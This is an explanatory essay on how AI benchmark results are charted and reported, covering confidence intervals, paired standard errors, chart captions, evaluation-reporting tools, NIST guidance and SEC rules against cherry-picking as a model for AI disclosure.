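Many AI companies draw error bars that cover only one standard error on each side of the score. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* shows a chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar doesn't overlap the others, and explains that this conclusion is wrong. If two scores have independent errors and the same standard error, s, the standard error of their difference is √2 × s, or about 1.4s. One-standard-error bars stop overlapping when the scores are 2s apart, and the scores of two equally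 good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

With 95% intervals, readers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a significant difference because the bars overlap. These bars stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The safest solution is to give an interval for the difference between the scores.

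That interval is much narrower if readers know which questions each model got right. Suppose an older model scores 83% on 500 questions and a newer one scores 87%. If b is the number of questions that only the newer model got right, c the number that only the older one got right, and n the total, then

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 35 and c = 15, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval for the gain is 1.3 to 6.7 points. Someone who has only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent and would get an interval from −0.4 to 8.4, which includes zero. The question-by-question results make the gain fairly clear, so companies with a real improvement have a reason to publish them.

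A chart's maker also needs to say which uncertainty the error bars cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results mix up different notions of performance. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions varies only from run to run, but an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions also depends on which ones the test included, so it needs a wider interval.

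Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model's score on its capabilities index. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The two ranges overlap so much that neither model can be confidently ranked first, but a chart without the bounds would show only a new leader.

### One caption, rewritten

This caption for METR's chart contains several of the errors described earlier:

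> AI can now work for 12 hours, and that doubles every three months.

A better one would be:

> This chart shows the length of software task that the best AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the estimate is 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). For 80% success, it is 70 minutes. The estimate for the best models at 50% success doubled every 3.3 months over the past year and every 4.7 months over the past three years. The data are from METR's 228 self-contained tasks, as corrected in March 2026.

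The new version specifies the kind of task, the success rate, and that the hours are human hours. It also includes two growth rates, so readers can see how much the choice of period matters. But it is about five times as long, and many people who share the chart will leave the new version out.

### Putting the caveats inside the image

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's notes on the limits of time horizons, often sees people overstate how precise the estimates are, even though METR publishes wide error bars with them. Caveats in a caption or a separate note are even easier to miss, because people can repost the image without them. Most pandemic posts on Twitter that argued a point added their own message to a screenshot from a reputable source.

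Details that would change a chart's message belong in the image, close enough to the data that they are hard to crop out. On METR's chart, the axis title could be "Task length at 50% success (human hours)", and the latest point could be shown with its confidence interval. The area above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, could be shaded. The title could include the start date.

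This won't always work. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, bars with a visible break didn't clearly stop people from exaggerating the differences. A readable image also has room for only three or four such details. The rest can go in notes, and METR's are a good model because they also list the conclusions that Kwa still defends. The notes include the effect of some choices that METR didn't make. For example, using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. Kwa adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, so chart makers shouldn't base a headline on a gap that small.

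Epoch AI's notes on its GPQA comparison are shorter but just as useful. They include the full data table with a significance test for each model, and state that the comparison covers only one model per company.

### What researchers and governments have proposed

Five days after the GPT-5 launch, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, responded to the faulty charts with *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025). The paper lists four common mistakes: no sign of uncertainty, cut-off axes, selective reporting and missing context. It notes that people had criticised Anthropic for leaving error bars out of its Claude Opus 4.1 announcement that week. The coalition wanted important details to appear at least in captions or footnotes, though a screenshot can easily cut these off. It also highlighted METR's disclosure that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve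 METR's post on GPT-5 before publication.

The coalition described three projects, and at least two have produced working tools. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results, which are otherwise spread across incompatible files and blog posts. Evaluation Cards combines those results with information about the benchmarks and models, and flags anything missing.

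Reuel and colleagues used it to examine 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The developers' zero may partly reflect how the database gathers results, since its software can miss settings that a company puts in a footnote.

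The project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, puts the share of results missing at least one item lower, at 78%. A chart showing a fall from 96.5% to 78% would be misleading, because the website covers 134,652 results and the mix of results may be different.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes one of the project's researchers, who expects reporting to improve once the community sets a standard. But Reuel and colleagues write that earlier forms and checklists never caught on widely, partly because evaluators had to repeat work they had already done for other documents. Their own system fills in most fields automatically, which gives it a better chance of being adopted.

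Governments have also issued advice, but none of it is binding. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary practices for running tests and reporting the results. Baack and colleagues, who counted the benchmarks in 2025's release announcements, make no recommendations, but they published their data and an interactive website where the maker of a chart can check which other companies highlighted the same benchmark.

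### How finance limits selective results

Investment advisers face a similar temptation to advertise only their best year or investment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated their advertising since 1961. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), which introduced the current rule, has a section headed "Anti-Cherry Picking Provisions". The National Law Review summarises it as barring advisers from including or excluding results, or presenting time periods, in a way that isn't fair and balanced.

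The rule also sets the periods that advertised returns must cover. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a page of staff answers, explains that these are one, five and ten years, shown with equal prominence and ending no earlier than the last calendar year-end. Returns for a younger portfolio must cover its whole life instead, and private funds are exempt from the set periods.

A similar convention for AI might use one, three and seven years. The table applies it to METR's 50% time horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

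| Period | Starting model | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Three years | GPT-4 | 180-fold | 6-fold |
| Seven years | GPT-2 | 22,000-fold | 4-fold |

Having to print all three rates would stop a company from presenting 12-fold growth as the normal pace and a sceptic from using the long-run average to hide the recent speed-up.

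The SEC's staff have also set conditions for advertising an extract, meaning the results of only some of a portfolio's investments. An adviser normally has to show results both before and after fees. The staff won't object if an extract shows only the results before fees, provided the adviser labels them clearly and shows the whole portfolio's results both ways. The whole portfolio's results must be at least as prominent as the extract, easy to compare with it, and cover its entire period. These are the staff's views and have no legal force, but they would suit AI charts well. A company could show its model's best benchmark result next to the results on every benchmark it ran, at the same size and over the same dates. As a counterpart to returns after fees, it could show the model's score at an ordinary price beside the score from a very expensive run.

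The marketing rule doesn't cover most AI benchmark charts, because it applies to advisers offering investment advice about securities, not to companies advertising chatbots. If an investment firm used METR's curve to attract money to an AI fund, the rule's general bans on misleading and unsubstantiated claims could apply. The set periods still wouldn't, because they apply only to investment returns.

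Broader anti-fraud laws could cover some charts. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of important facts, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers shares in private companies too, but a company generally violates it only by acting knowingly or recklessly. If an AI company put a misleading chart in the prospectus for a public share offering, investors could also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act, usually without proving intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act protects customers from deceptive business practices. But these laws apply only when the misleading point is important enough to affect a decision, so a missing error bar would rarely violate them. They also don't require companies to show particular benchmarks or dates.

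### What disclosure costs

Disclosure rules have met resistance even in finance. The SEC received more than 90 comment letters on its proposal, many from people worried about the work involved, and dropped a proposed requirement for advisers to review and approve their advertisements in advance. In 2025 its staff also relaxed how they treat measures such as volatility, because calculating them after fees could be impossible or could confuse investors.

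An AI chart with eight settings per model would confuse people. Evaluation Cards addresses this with two views of the same record. Researchers see the names of the missing settings, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A company could do the same by publishing a simple chart that links to a full table of settings.

Some information should stay private. The Canadian post lists three kinds: dangerous material, such as questions about weapons; ways to bypass a model's safeguards; and test questions that could enter another model's training data. It suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies than to the public and warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their prompts and computing costs from rivals, but they could publish the price a customer would pay for the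 same run.

None of these reasons justifies hiding how many benchmarks a company ran or how many attempts each model had. They also don't usually prevent a company from publishing the result for each question. A company can publish a numbered list of passes and failures without revealing the questions, and a reader needs only that list to calculate the narrower interval in the 500-question example.
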